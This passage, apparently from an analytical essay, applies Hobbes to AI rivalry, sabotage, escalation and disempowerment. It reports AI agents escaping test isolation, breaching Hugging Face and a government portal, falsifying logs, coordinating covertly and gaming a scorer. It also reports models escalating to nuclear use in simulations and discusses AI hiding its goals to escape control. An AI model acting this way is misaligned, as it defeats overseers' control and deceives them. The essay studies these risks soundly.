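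Protecting a project from all of this would be very hard. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They conclude that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, but they want governments to make it safer. States could tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and open them to inspection so that nobody attacks one that only runs consumer services.

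Sabotage under MAIM is a less destructive form of Hobbes's anticipation, and more tempting than war, because its first targets are computers and not people. Suppose two rivals each expect to get half of what they dispute, but one expects its share to fall to a tenth unless it stops the other's AI project. Sabotage with an even chance of preventing that 0.4 loss would be worth 0.2. If a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1 on the same scale, sabotage is worthwhile as long as it has less than a 20 percent chance of starting one. Most leaders would put the risk from a hidden cyberattack well below that.

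But the saboteur has to attack again whenever the rival rebuilds. If each attack had a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of war over ten attacks would be about 40 percent.

Critics have questioned whether the comparison with nuclear deterrence works. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, argues that MAIM could make conflict more likely. MAIM threatens to punish research before it has hurt anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack that everybody could see. MAIM also gives states a reason to act early, because a project is easiest to stop before it succeeds, while a state with missile submarines at sea gains nothing by hurrying.

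David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts much of the idea but asks what would have to change for it to deter anyone. His essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) focuses on what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues most fear the point at which AI carries out AI research without any human help. But companies such as Anthropic are handing this work to AI gradually, so a rival would have to decide whether to attack when AI led half of it, nine-tenths of it, or only when no humans were involved. The rival would also have to learn AI's actual share of the work in time to act.

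In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could see enough of their rivals' progress, or do enough lasting damage to it, for mutual sabotage to work. Two past attacks on nuclear programmes lend some support to their doubts. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues offer as a model, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, which Iran then replaced. After Israel bombed the Iraqi reactor, Iraq began a larger nuclear programme in secret. An AI company that keeps copies of its model in several places could likewise carry on after losing a data centre.

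Defenders of MAIM could reply that even a short delay matters if leads are short, since sabotage that sets a project back four months would erase a four-month lead. Nuclear threats have often been vague too, and vagueness may make an opponent more careful. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspection.

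The critics have the stronger argument about stability. MAIM may well describe what frightened governments would try, but it gives them little time to respond. A government may act too late if it waits for clear evidence, or attack a harmless project if it doesn't.

### Decisions in minutes

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The alarm was indeed false, because the system had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

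Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to leave less time for such judgement. Each side would automate more of its forces to keep up with the other, and some governments might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of that decision, but a weaker state that was falling behind might be tempted to break its promise. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", so that it could still launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders.

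The dead hand is an ambiguous precedent because it may have given leaders time. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch in a hurry. Guaranteeing an automatic response to an actual explosion is also much less dangerous than automating the reaction to a warning.

Two studies that put language models in charge of imaginary countries give little sign that AI would judge more calmly than frightened people do. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations with five models, all now long out of date. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each governed a country for 14 turns, choosing actions that ranged from diplomatic messages to nuclear strikes. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in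 nuclear attacks, even in scenarios that began without a conflict.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play one another in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose what to announce and what to do, which could differ. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which went up to complete surrender. In 86 percent of the games, an accident built into the simulation made an action more severe than the model had intended.

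The most worrying result is that GPT-5.2 escalated sharply as the end approached in games with a known last turn. It won three-quarters of those games, whereas it was restrained in games with no fixed end and lost all of them. An expected shift in power works like a deadline, because the weakening side expects to lose unless it acts by a certain date.

None of this shows what a government advised by AI would do. The sample is small, and Payne had no human players for comparison. A model may also treat an imaginary war as a game to win, since nobody dies in it. But an AI system could affect a real decision without having the authority to launch weapons, because a president with six minutes to respond may simply accept its recommendation.

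China and the United States have at least discussed the problem. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Trump and Xi went further, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The difference matters because a drone that shoots down an aircraft over the Taiwan Strait could start a war without being part of a major operation. "Involved" could also mean anything from spending a week planning an attack to pressing a button when a computer prompts them.

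### A breach that no government ordered

Hobbes's kings decide where to point their guns, but AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, can cross a border without a government deciding to send them. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. No government had ordered the breach. Earlier that summer, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they did by falsifying logs.

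Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an American attack. China would have more reason to suspect one if an American company's AI agent entered one of its government's networks during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese investigators might find false logs, and they would know that American strategists had recommended covert sabotage. A denial from Washington would not prove its innocence, since a guilty government would also deny involvement.

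Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover, but it also means that a government could mistake a malfunction for sabotage and retaliate for an attack that never happened.

A king could learn a good deal about his neighbour's intentions from a spy watching the frontier forts, but a government can learn much less about what a private company's software will do next by watching the government next door. Even two governments that trusted each other completely would therefore need some way to find out quickly what had happened.

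### AI as a watchman and inspector

AI could also give states more time. It can compare thousands of satellite images overnight and detect a new field hospital near a border. An officer in Petrov's position could have used it to check how often sunlight had triggered false satellite warnings before. Rendall and colleagues think advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone than people to emotional errors in a crisis.

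The drawback of inspection has always been that inspectors learn secrets. A company that opened its data centre to foreign experts might reveal the methods that gave it its lead. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest sending an AI inspector instead, which would examine the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model. Engineers could erase the AI after its report, so it would not retain secrets as a human inspector would.

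Each side would still worry that the other had tampered with the inspector or trained a model to deceive it. The two sides might build an inspector together, or each might send its own. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call the idea speculative.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verification in general. They model the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence and races only if it thinks others will. Proof that the others aren't racing is therefore enough to keep a state from racing, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by cheating even if it knows the other will keep its word.

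They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, the conditions under which inspection has worked in the past. It looks doubtful that the project would be easy to distinguish, because the leading companies train their most advanced models on the same kinds of chips that serve their customers, and often sell those models to the public. An agreement would be easier to check if it limited something visible, such as the number of chips in a data centre. But as training methods improved, a permitted data centre could do more each year, so the limit would have to keep falling.

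### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a small step towards giving each other warning. Both governments said they would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The main difference is that the American statement uses "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI of every kind.

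Neither statement defined what counts as an incident, and specialists who spoke to VOA gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That would cover a breach like the Australian one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital, which might exclude a breach like the Australian one. Triolo added that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it could only warn others about breaches it knew of.

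Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let each side alert the other directly and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

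Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. That same week, the American government tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese users abroad. By 21 November there was no public sign that the channel had begun operating.

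Messages between states also have to reach the people watching for an attack. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators thought it might be an American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but nobody had passed the message to the radar crew. President Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch, and it took several minutes for officers to see that the rocket was heading out to sea.

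If the channel works, it should help most with accidents, because both governments would then want the truth to come out. It would do much less about a deliberate bid for dominance, which no government would announce. Even after an accident, a government would have to back its warning with evidence, such as the agent's instructions and the records of what it did. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how it protects sensitive information, and a rival could learn from these records how a company's best systems work.

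## Whether AI could destroy the states that compete over it

Two governments can sort out an accident if both survive it. Hobbes could usually assume they would, but AI, like nuclear weapons, could threaten a people's survival. An enemy could use AI to kill a whole people on purpose. Someone could use it to make a weapon that spreads beyond its target. Or states could lose control of the AI itself, which would then serve none of them.

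### Deliberate killing

The massacres Hobbes wrote about took time and many willing soldiers. More recent massacres have also needed many killers. In Rwanda in 1994, perhaps 200,000 soldiers, militia members and civilians took part in killing at least half a million people in about a hundred days, mostly with machetes, clubs and guns. A state with enough autonomous weapons could kill as many people with a few operators, and it wouldn't have to worry about soldiers refusing the order.

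AI would make mass killing easier, but it would not give an enemy a reason to do it. A victor who wants to tax the defeated population will still spare it. The threatened people can also surrender, bargain or threaten to retaliate, because somebody on the other side decides whether the killing continues.

### Weapons that spread

A state that released a contagious disease could not control where it spread, so it would endanger its own people even if the enemy never retaliated. That gives most governments a good reason not to try. But the Soviet Union developed smallpox and plague as weapons after it had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. A government might also hope to vaccinate its own people first, and an AI that helped it develop the disease might help it develop the vaccine, though vaccinating a whole country in secret would be very hard.

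Small groups worry people more, since some of their members might be willing to die. Barnett and Scher expect developers to release highly capable models openly, which could help such groups make biological weapons. They doubt that better defences would solve the problem, because these weapons look much easier to use than to defend against. If they are right, there would be a new form of Hobbes's equality, because a few people with a laboratory might be able to destroy a state by a secret plot.

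The direct evidence that AI helps beginners with laboratory work is weak so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Four of the 77 people who could use AI models completed the main set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet, and the difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but that could have been chance.

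So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It also tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The result is a good reason to doubt that those older models could enable an amateur to make a weapon, but it is weak evidence about newer models or about how much AI could help a trained scientist.

Even a terrible epidemic need not destroy a people. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population from 1347 to 1351, but the kingdoms of England and France survived and soon resumed their war. But someone who wanted to kill everybody might release several diseases at once, for which there is no precedent.

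### An army that belongs to no side

Hobbes comes closest to the danger of losing control of AI in his remarks on generals. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan* he says that the people of Rome set up Julius Caesar against the senate, and that Caesar then won over his army and made himself master of both the senate and the people. The sultans of Egypt also lost control of their soldiers when the Mamluks, slave soldiers they had bought and relied on, killed the sultan in 1250 and took power.

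But people could obey Caesar and the Mamluks. Both wanted taxes and recruits, so they had reasons to protect the people who supplied them. Ten years after taking power, the Mamluks defeated a Mongol army that might have overrun Egypt. An AI that had escaped its makers might want nothing that people could offer. Surrendering to it would be pointless if it only wanted a city's electricity. Threats wouldn't work either, because the AI would have no cities of its own to lose.

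Loss of control also has a different source from the other dangers. A state that builds powerful AI to keep up with its rivals endangers its own subjects even if no rival ever attacks. Forts don't carry this risk, since a fort may fail to keep an enemy out but does not attack the people it protects. Hobbes thought that states upheld their subjects' industry by staying armed against each other, but arming with powerful AI would threaten that industry.

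### Why racing might lead to loss of control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a state racing to build superintelligence risks losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of what it builds. Arms races have always carried the first two risks. The third is new, and a state can't avoid it by winning. The argument that racing would lead to loss of control depends on three premises.

1. Racing makes states cut back on safety work.
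2. An AI whose goals differ from its makers' goals tends to seek power.
3. Once such an AI is capable enough, nobody can stop it.

The case for the first premise is that safe AI takes longer to build than AI whose makers ignore safety. A race leaves less time for work on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. It also encourages secrecy, so researchers in rival countries share less of what they learn. And the least careful project may decide what happens to everyone. If ten projects each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one made this mistake would be about 40 percent.

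One objection is that no government wants weapons that disobey it, so self-interest should make it careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, even argued for racing on safety grounds, writing in 2024 that a healthy American lead would let the United States use some of that lead to work on alignment when it mattered most. Rendall and colleagues reply that this only works if the government wants to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* adds that the pace needed for a decisive military advantage would leave almost no time to develop reliable ways of controlling the AI.

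Self-interest would probably keep governments from neglecting the risk completely, but a government can understand the risk and still accept some of it to avoid defeat. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a full race has begun, noting that China does not obviously talk or act as if it were racing to superintelligence and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. The first premise is therefore about what would happen in a race, and the present rivalry may not be one.

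The second premise rests on how developers train AI. They reward a system for results that stand in for what they want, and the system may find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers can see what it does but often not why, and very different goals can produce the same good behaviour in tests. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. More resources and more time in operation would usually help a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is.

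Hobbes says something similar about people in chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, where he describes "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which arises because a man can't be sure of keeping what he has without getting more. But Hobbes's men want to go on living well. An AI whose only goal is to translate a contract has no use for wealth or an army, and developers might be able to build systems whose goals all end with the task. Rendall and colleagues answer that competition would favour systems with open-ended goals, because states will want AI that increases their power, and states that don't gather power will lose influence to those that do. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to humanity's survival or that it is no threat at all.

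On the third premise, a superintelligent AI could copy itself to other computers, persuade people to leave it running, or steal secrets to bargain with. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, suggested in 2016 that such an AI might send its code to foreign governments that had little to lose and promise to help them rule the world. Hostility between states would then give the AI allies, just as Cortés gained allies from hostility between the peoples of Mexico.

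The main objection is that an AI would for a long time need people to supply electricity, repairs and spare parts, and they could stop. Weaker systems would also probably try to escape first and fail, which would give people some warning. Rendall and colleagues think people could stop such an AI only before it became superintelligent, and that it would have reason to hide its goals until then. Experts disagree about whether anyone would notice in time.

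The objection is strong for today's AI but much weaker for a future system that already runs factories and power stations. Between those two stages, people might fear that the AI was about to take over, and the AI might expect them to shut it down. Rendall and colleagues point out that each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate. Hobbes's individuals attack each other out of the same distrust.

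### What the Hugging Face attack showed

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 offers some evidence on all three premises. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised some of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

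Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. More than half of them joined the attack.

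Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They joined the attack even though they recognised in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their tasks.

This supports part of the second premise. OpenAI had given the agents an ordinary goal, and they pursued it by gaining access, information and allies that nobody had authorised. But there is no sign that they sought lasting power. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for the test's answers, whereas Wijk and colleagues later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Fortune also reported OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent, but this is only partly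 reassuring because the theory doesn't require malice. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who builds a dam and floods an anthill without hating ants.

The evidence on whether people could stop such agents is mixed. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and nothing suggests that any agent survived outside human control. But Wijk and colleagues could not explain why so many runs ended at once, and OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or not acted on several earlier signs. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Axios' *AI's agent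 containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

The attack provides the least evidence for the first premise, since nobody has shown that competition with China or anyone else caused OpenAI's mistakes. The investigation was also limited because its data left out a small part of the activity. There was so much to read that Wijk and colleagues used AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", for much of the analysis. OpenAI could also remove confidential material before publication, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it.

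### An AI that rules

A state with a decisive strategic advantage could replace anarchy among states with its own rule. Rendall and colleagues add that if superintelligence escaped human control, "it might itself become the hierarch", meaning the ruler at the top. In that case, anarchy among states would end without any state having won.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney and his co-author Devanshu Singh write in *Bounding Superpowers* (2024) that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Hobbes called the commonwealth a "mortal god", to which people owe their peace and defence. But it consists of people and gets its strength from their obedience, so it dies if they stop obeying. A superintelligence that ran its own machines would not depend on people's obedience.

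By Hobbes's own reasoning, people should obey such a ruler if it protected them. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* gives a reason to hope that it would. The paper argues that a superintelligence with no rivals would have an "encompassing interest" in what people produce, which would make it "a rational autocrat rather than a ravager". The economist Mancur Olson made a similar argument about bandits: a roving bandit takes everything and moves on, while one who settles down leaves people enough to keep working, so that he can rob them again next year. If there were several superintelligences, people could flee from a bad one to another, and competition would also limit what each took.

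These arguments are good for an AI that profits from human work. They fail if the AI can get everything it wants more easily from machines, or if its goals have nothing to do with output. Such an AI might not protect people who are in its way, just as a farmer doesn't protect wild plants growing where he wants to put a barn.

Deudney and Singh approach the problem through republican constitutionalism, the tradition of protecting people by dividing and limiting power. In his earlier book *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney argued that people need protection both from anarchy and from rulers whom nobody can check. Hobbes accepted unchecked rulers as necessary to escape anarchy, and accepting one looks much worse if the ruler isn't human. But constitutions work partly because officials, soldiers and voters can refuse to cooperate with a ruler who breaks the rules. A superintelligence that didn't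 need their cooperation could ignore their refusal, so people would have to set limits on it before building it.

### Whether fear would hold states back

Hobbes thought that the fear of death makes people want peace. The fear of being destroyed together might likewise make states careful with AI, but that depends on how bad they think the alternative is. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

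A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose two states are building superintelligence. The state that finishes first has a 20 percent chance of losing control if it rushed and a 10 percent chance if it was careful. If both rush or both are careful, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one rushes, it has a 60 percent chance of finishing first. Each government values its own victory at 1, its rival's victory at v, and loss of control at 0.

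If the rival is careful, being careful is worth 0.45 + 0.45v and rushing is worth 0.48 + 0.36v. If the rival rushes, being careful is worth 0.36 + 0.48v and rushing is worth 0.4 + 0.4v. So being careful is better against a careful rival if v is above one third, and against a rushing rival if v is above one half.

| Value of a rival's victory (v) | Best choice if the rival is careful | Best choice if the rival rushes |
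|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rush | Rush |
| 0.4 | Be careful | Rush |
| 0.6 | Be careful | Be careful |

At v = 0, which is roughly the view behind "Better dead than Red", both states rush and each gets 0.4, although each would get 0.45 if both were careful. At v = 0.4, each state is careful only if it trusts the other to be careful.

Hobbes's account of conquest implies a fairly high v for ordinary subjects, since they could keep working under a conqueror. They should therefore want their government to be careful. But rulers decide whether to rush, and they have more to fear from coming second, since a ruler who loses to a rival may lose his power, his freedom or his life.

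The model also assumes that both governments know the risks. If a government believed rushing raised the chance of losing control only from 10 to 11 percent, it would rush unless it thought a rival's victory was at least 93 percent as good as its own. So a state may race because it doesn't believe in the danger, even if it would be terrified if it did.

Expert estimates give governments little help in deciding how likely AI is to destroy them. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer was a 5 or 10 percent chance, depending on the wording, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the same survey, according to Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance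 that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median among people with excellent records in forecasting other events was about 0.4 percent.

They all answered before the recent progress in AI agents, so their estimates may be out of date. Only about 15 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted replied, and the most worried may have been more likely to answer. Knowing a lot about AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting a kind of event that has never happened. Still, even a 3 percent chance of extinction would be far too high for a government to ignore.

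Hobbes thought people often fear a lesser power more than a greater one. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, he says that invisible spirits have more power than other men, but that "the fear of the latter is commonly the greater fear". An uncontrolled superintelligence is, for now, much like those invisible spirits, whereas a rival state has an army, and presidents are briefed on it. Many governments would therefore probably fear the rival more, even if the AI were more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues, for example, quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

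Nuclear weapons were easier to fear than AI because people could see photographs of Hiroshima. A frightening accident with AI might have a similar effect, but only if people survived it and agreed on what caused it. A long period without accidents could have the opposite effect. Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success at alignment would make governments complacent, as the absence of nuclear war has made many people complacent about deterrence.

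Fear may do more to encourage smaller kinds of cooperation. In an ordinary arms race, a state can be pleased when its rival's weapons don't work. But a state that believes AI could escape human control has reason to want its rival's AI to stay under control, since a failure there could kill its own people. Rendall and colleagues therefore think states should share what they learn about alignment. They note that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

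This would work even if neither side trusted the other enough to slow down. But the comparison with warhead locks isn't exact, because making an AI reliably do what its owner wants also makes it a better weapon, while a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful. A government might therefore keep its best alignment methods secret.

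## What happens if rulers no longer need their subjects' work

A government whose AI always obeyed it would have solved the problem of losing control of it, but it might also stop needing the people it governed. Those people could then lose its protection even in peacetime.

Hobbes thought rulers would always need their subjects. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, he says that a monarch's riches, power and honour "arise only from the riches, strength, and reputation of his subjects", because no king can be rich, glorious or secure if his subjects are poor, contemptible, or too weak to fight their enemies. In chapter 18, he says that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, whose vigour is the rulers' own strength.

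The passage in chapter 19 is part of Hobbes's case for monarchy. He says a corrupt member of an assembly may gain more from giving treacherous advice, or from a civil war, than from public prosperity, whereas a king's private interest is the same as the public's. He admits that a king may take everything one subject owns to enrich a favourite. But a king who did this to everybody would ruin himself, because his subjects are his only source of wealth. The argument depends on this premise, and AI could make it false by giving rulers another source.

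### How rivalry abroad protects people at home

A king without enemies could live comfortably on the income from a few estates and neglect the rest of the country, but a king with armed neighbours needs an army, and therefore recruits fit to fight and taxpayers who can afford to pay them. In his chapter for Prokhovnik and Slomp, Sorell points out that a sovereign who lets his subjects become poor may be unable to maintain an army against invaders or rebels. Subjects who starve no longer owe him obedience. Hostility between kings therefore gives each of them a selfish reason to protect his subjects' work.

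Rulers' need for their subjects' work also gives those subjects some power over them. From 1634 Charles I demanded that the English pay for warships to defend them from the Dutch navy. Evrigenis describes how the demand spread inland from the coast and led to a lawsuit against John Hampden, who had refused to pay. Charles won the case, but in 1640 he needed much more money to fight the Scots and had to summon Parliament for the first time in eleven years. Parliament wanted concessions before it would pay. Hobbes deplored such bargaining and blamed it for the civil war. A king with machines that could build and sail his warships would not have had to bargain.

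The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that European states became more responsive to their people because they relied on those people to wage war. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) builds on his argument, adding that South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic rulers and became democracies about two generations later. Both countries faced a hostile neighbour they could not hope to resist with an uneducated and hungry population.

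But rulers who need people's work do not always treat them well. After the Black Death made workers scarce across Europe, wages rose in much of the west, while lords in much of the east gradually bound peasants to the land. North Korea has kept an army of about a million through decades of hostility with the South, yet hundreds of thousands of its people starved in the 1990s. A ruler who needs his subjects has a good reason to keep most of them alive and working, but a much weaker reason to make them free or comfortable. Hobbes's exception for kings requires only the first reason, so it could hold under a fairly harsh ruler.

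### Two accounts of what AI would change

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, say that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. Another chapter says that leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people". Drago and Laine expect AI to end this dependence. Companies would first stop hiring junior staff, then dismiss people at increasingly senior levels. Governments would live on taxes from AI companies and lose their financial reason to pay for the schools, courts and roads that make people productive. Many parents might still want a human teacher for their children, but the state would gain nothing by paying one.

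The term "intelligence curse" is modeled on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and leave many people poor. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil, because oil runs out and a ruler who relies on it still needs people to guard the wells and run the ministries.

Kulveit and colleagues say that people keep culture and the economy, as well as the state, roughly in line with what they want in two ways. They do it deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do it by being needed, because these systems stop working if people stop taking part. This second way is easy to overlook because it has always been there. States, for example, need people to pay taxes, enforce the law and serve in the police and army. In 1917 the tsar abdicated within days of a mutiny by soldiers who had been ordered to fire on crowds in Petrograd. He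 might have kept his throne if his army had been made up of obedient machines.

The two accounts differ over who would end up in charge. Drago and Laine expect the people who own or govern the AI to stay in control, at least for a while, and everybody else to lose influence. Hobbes's sovereign would remain but no longer need his subjects. Kulveit and colleagues think that rulers could lose control too, eventually leaving no human sovereign except in name. Politicians would take AI's advice on which laws to pass, then let it write them, and finally rely on it to tell them what the law is. Nobody would have to plan this, and each AI system might do exactly what people asked of it.

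They also see different problems with a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Drago and Laine doubt that states would pay it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if states did, people who had once supported the state through taxes would depend on it for food. Drago and Laine want to keep people useful by developing AI that makes workers more productive and by spreading control of it widely. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

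*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence.

AI may not end rulers' need for their subjects' work. AI companies need paying customers, reliable electricity and chips from factories in several countries, and mass unemployment or unrest could disrupt all of these. But a disruption might only delay the change, and governments that feared their rivals would have a strong reason to resume AI development.

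### When machines are the better investment

In Hobbes's world, a king had to look after his people to keep up with his neighbours, but doing so might make him fall behind if machines did the work and the fighting. Drago and Laine warn that a state which taxed AI to pay for a basic income could lose ground to states that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to push governments towards replacing people with AI.

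How far a country would fall behind by paying its people depends on the kind of payment. Suppose the number of machines a country has determines its strength, and the machines can increase their number by a fifth every year. One country puts everything into new machines. A second pays its people a fixed amount each year, equal to 5 percent of the machines it started with. A third pays them 5 percent of the machines it has that year, so their income grows with the economy. The table shows how many machines each country has, as a multiple of its starting number.

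| Years | No payment | Fixed payment | Growing payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 38 | 29 | 16 |
| 30 | 237 | 178 | 66 |

The country that pays its people a fixed amount never falls more than a quarter behind its rival, because the payment soon becomes a tiny part of its output. That gap is probably too small to tempt an enemy, especially if the country has nuclear weapons. The country that shares its growth has little more than a quarter of its rival's strength after thirty years. So competition might push rulers to hold people's incomes down, but it would not force them to let people starve.

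The fixed payment would be enough only if prices did not rise. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing more expensive even as the economy grew. A ruler who could easily afford the payment might also see no reason to make it.

### What happened in oil states

Nobody has yet governed a country that doesn't need human work, but some rulers get most of their money from oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. He found some evidence that oil lets rulers keep taxes low and spend more on patronage and security forces.

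Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with oil may differ from others in ways that such comparisons miss, such as having had weak institutions long before anyone drilled there. They therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods, and found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, oil hinders democracy when the money goes directly to the ruler, which fits Hobbes's account of a ruler's interests.

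Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Part of the difference is due to timing, since Oman began exporting oil in the 1960s and Equatorial Guinea's boom came in the 1990s.

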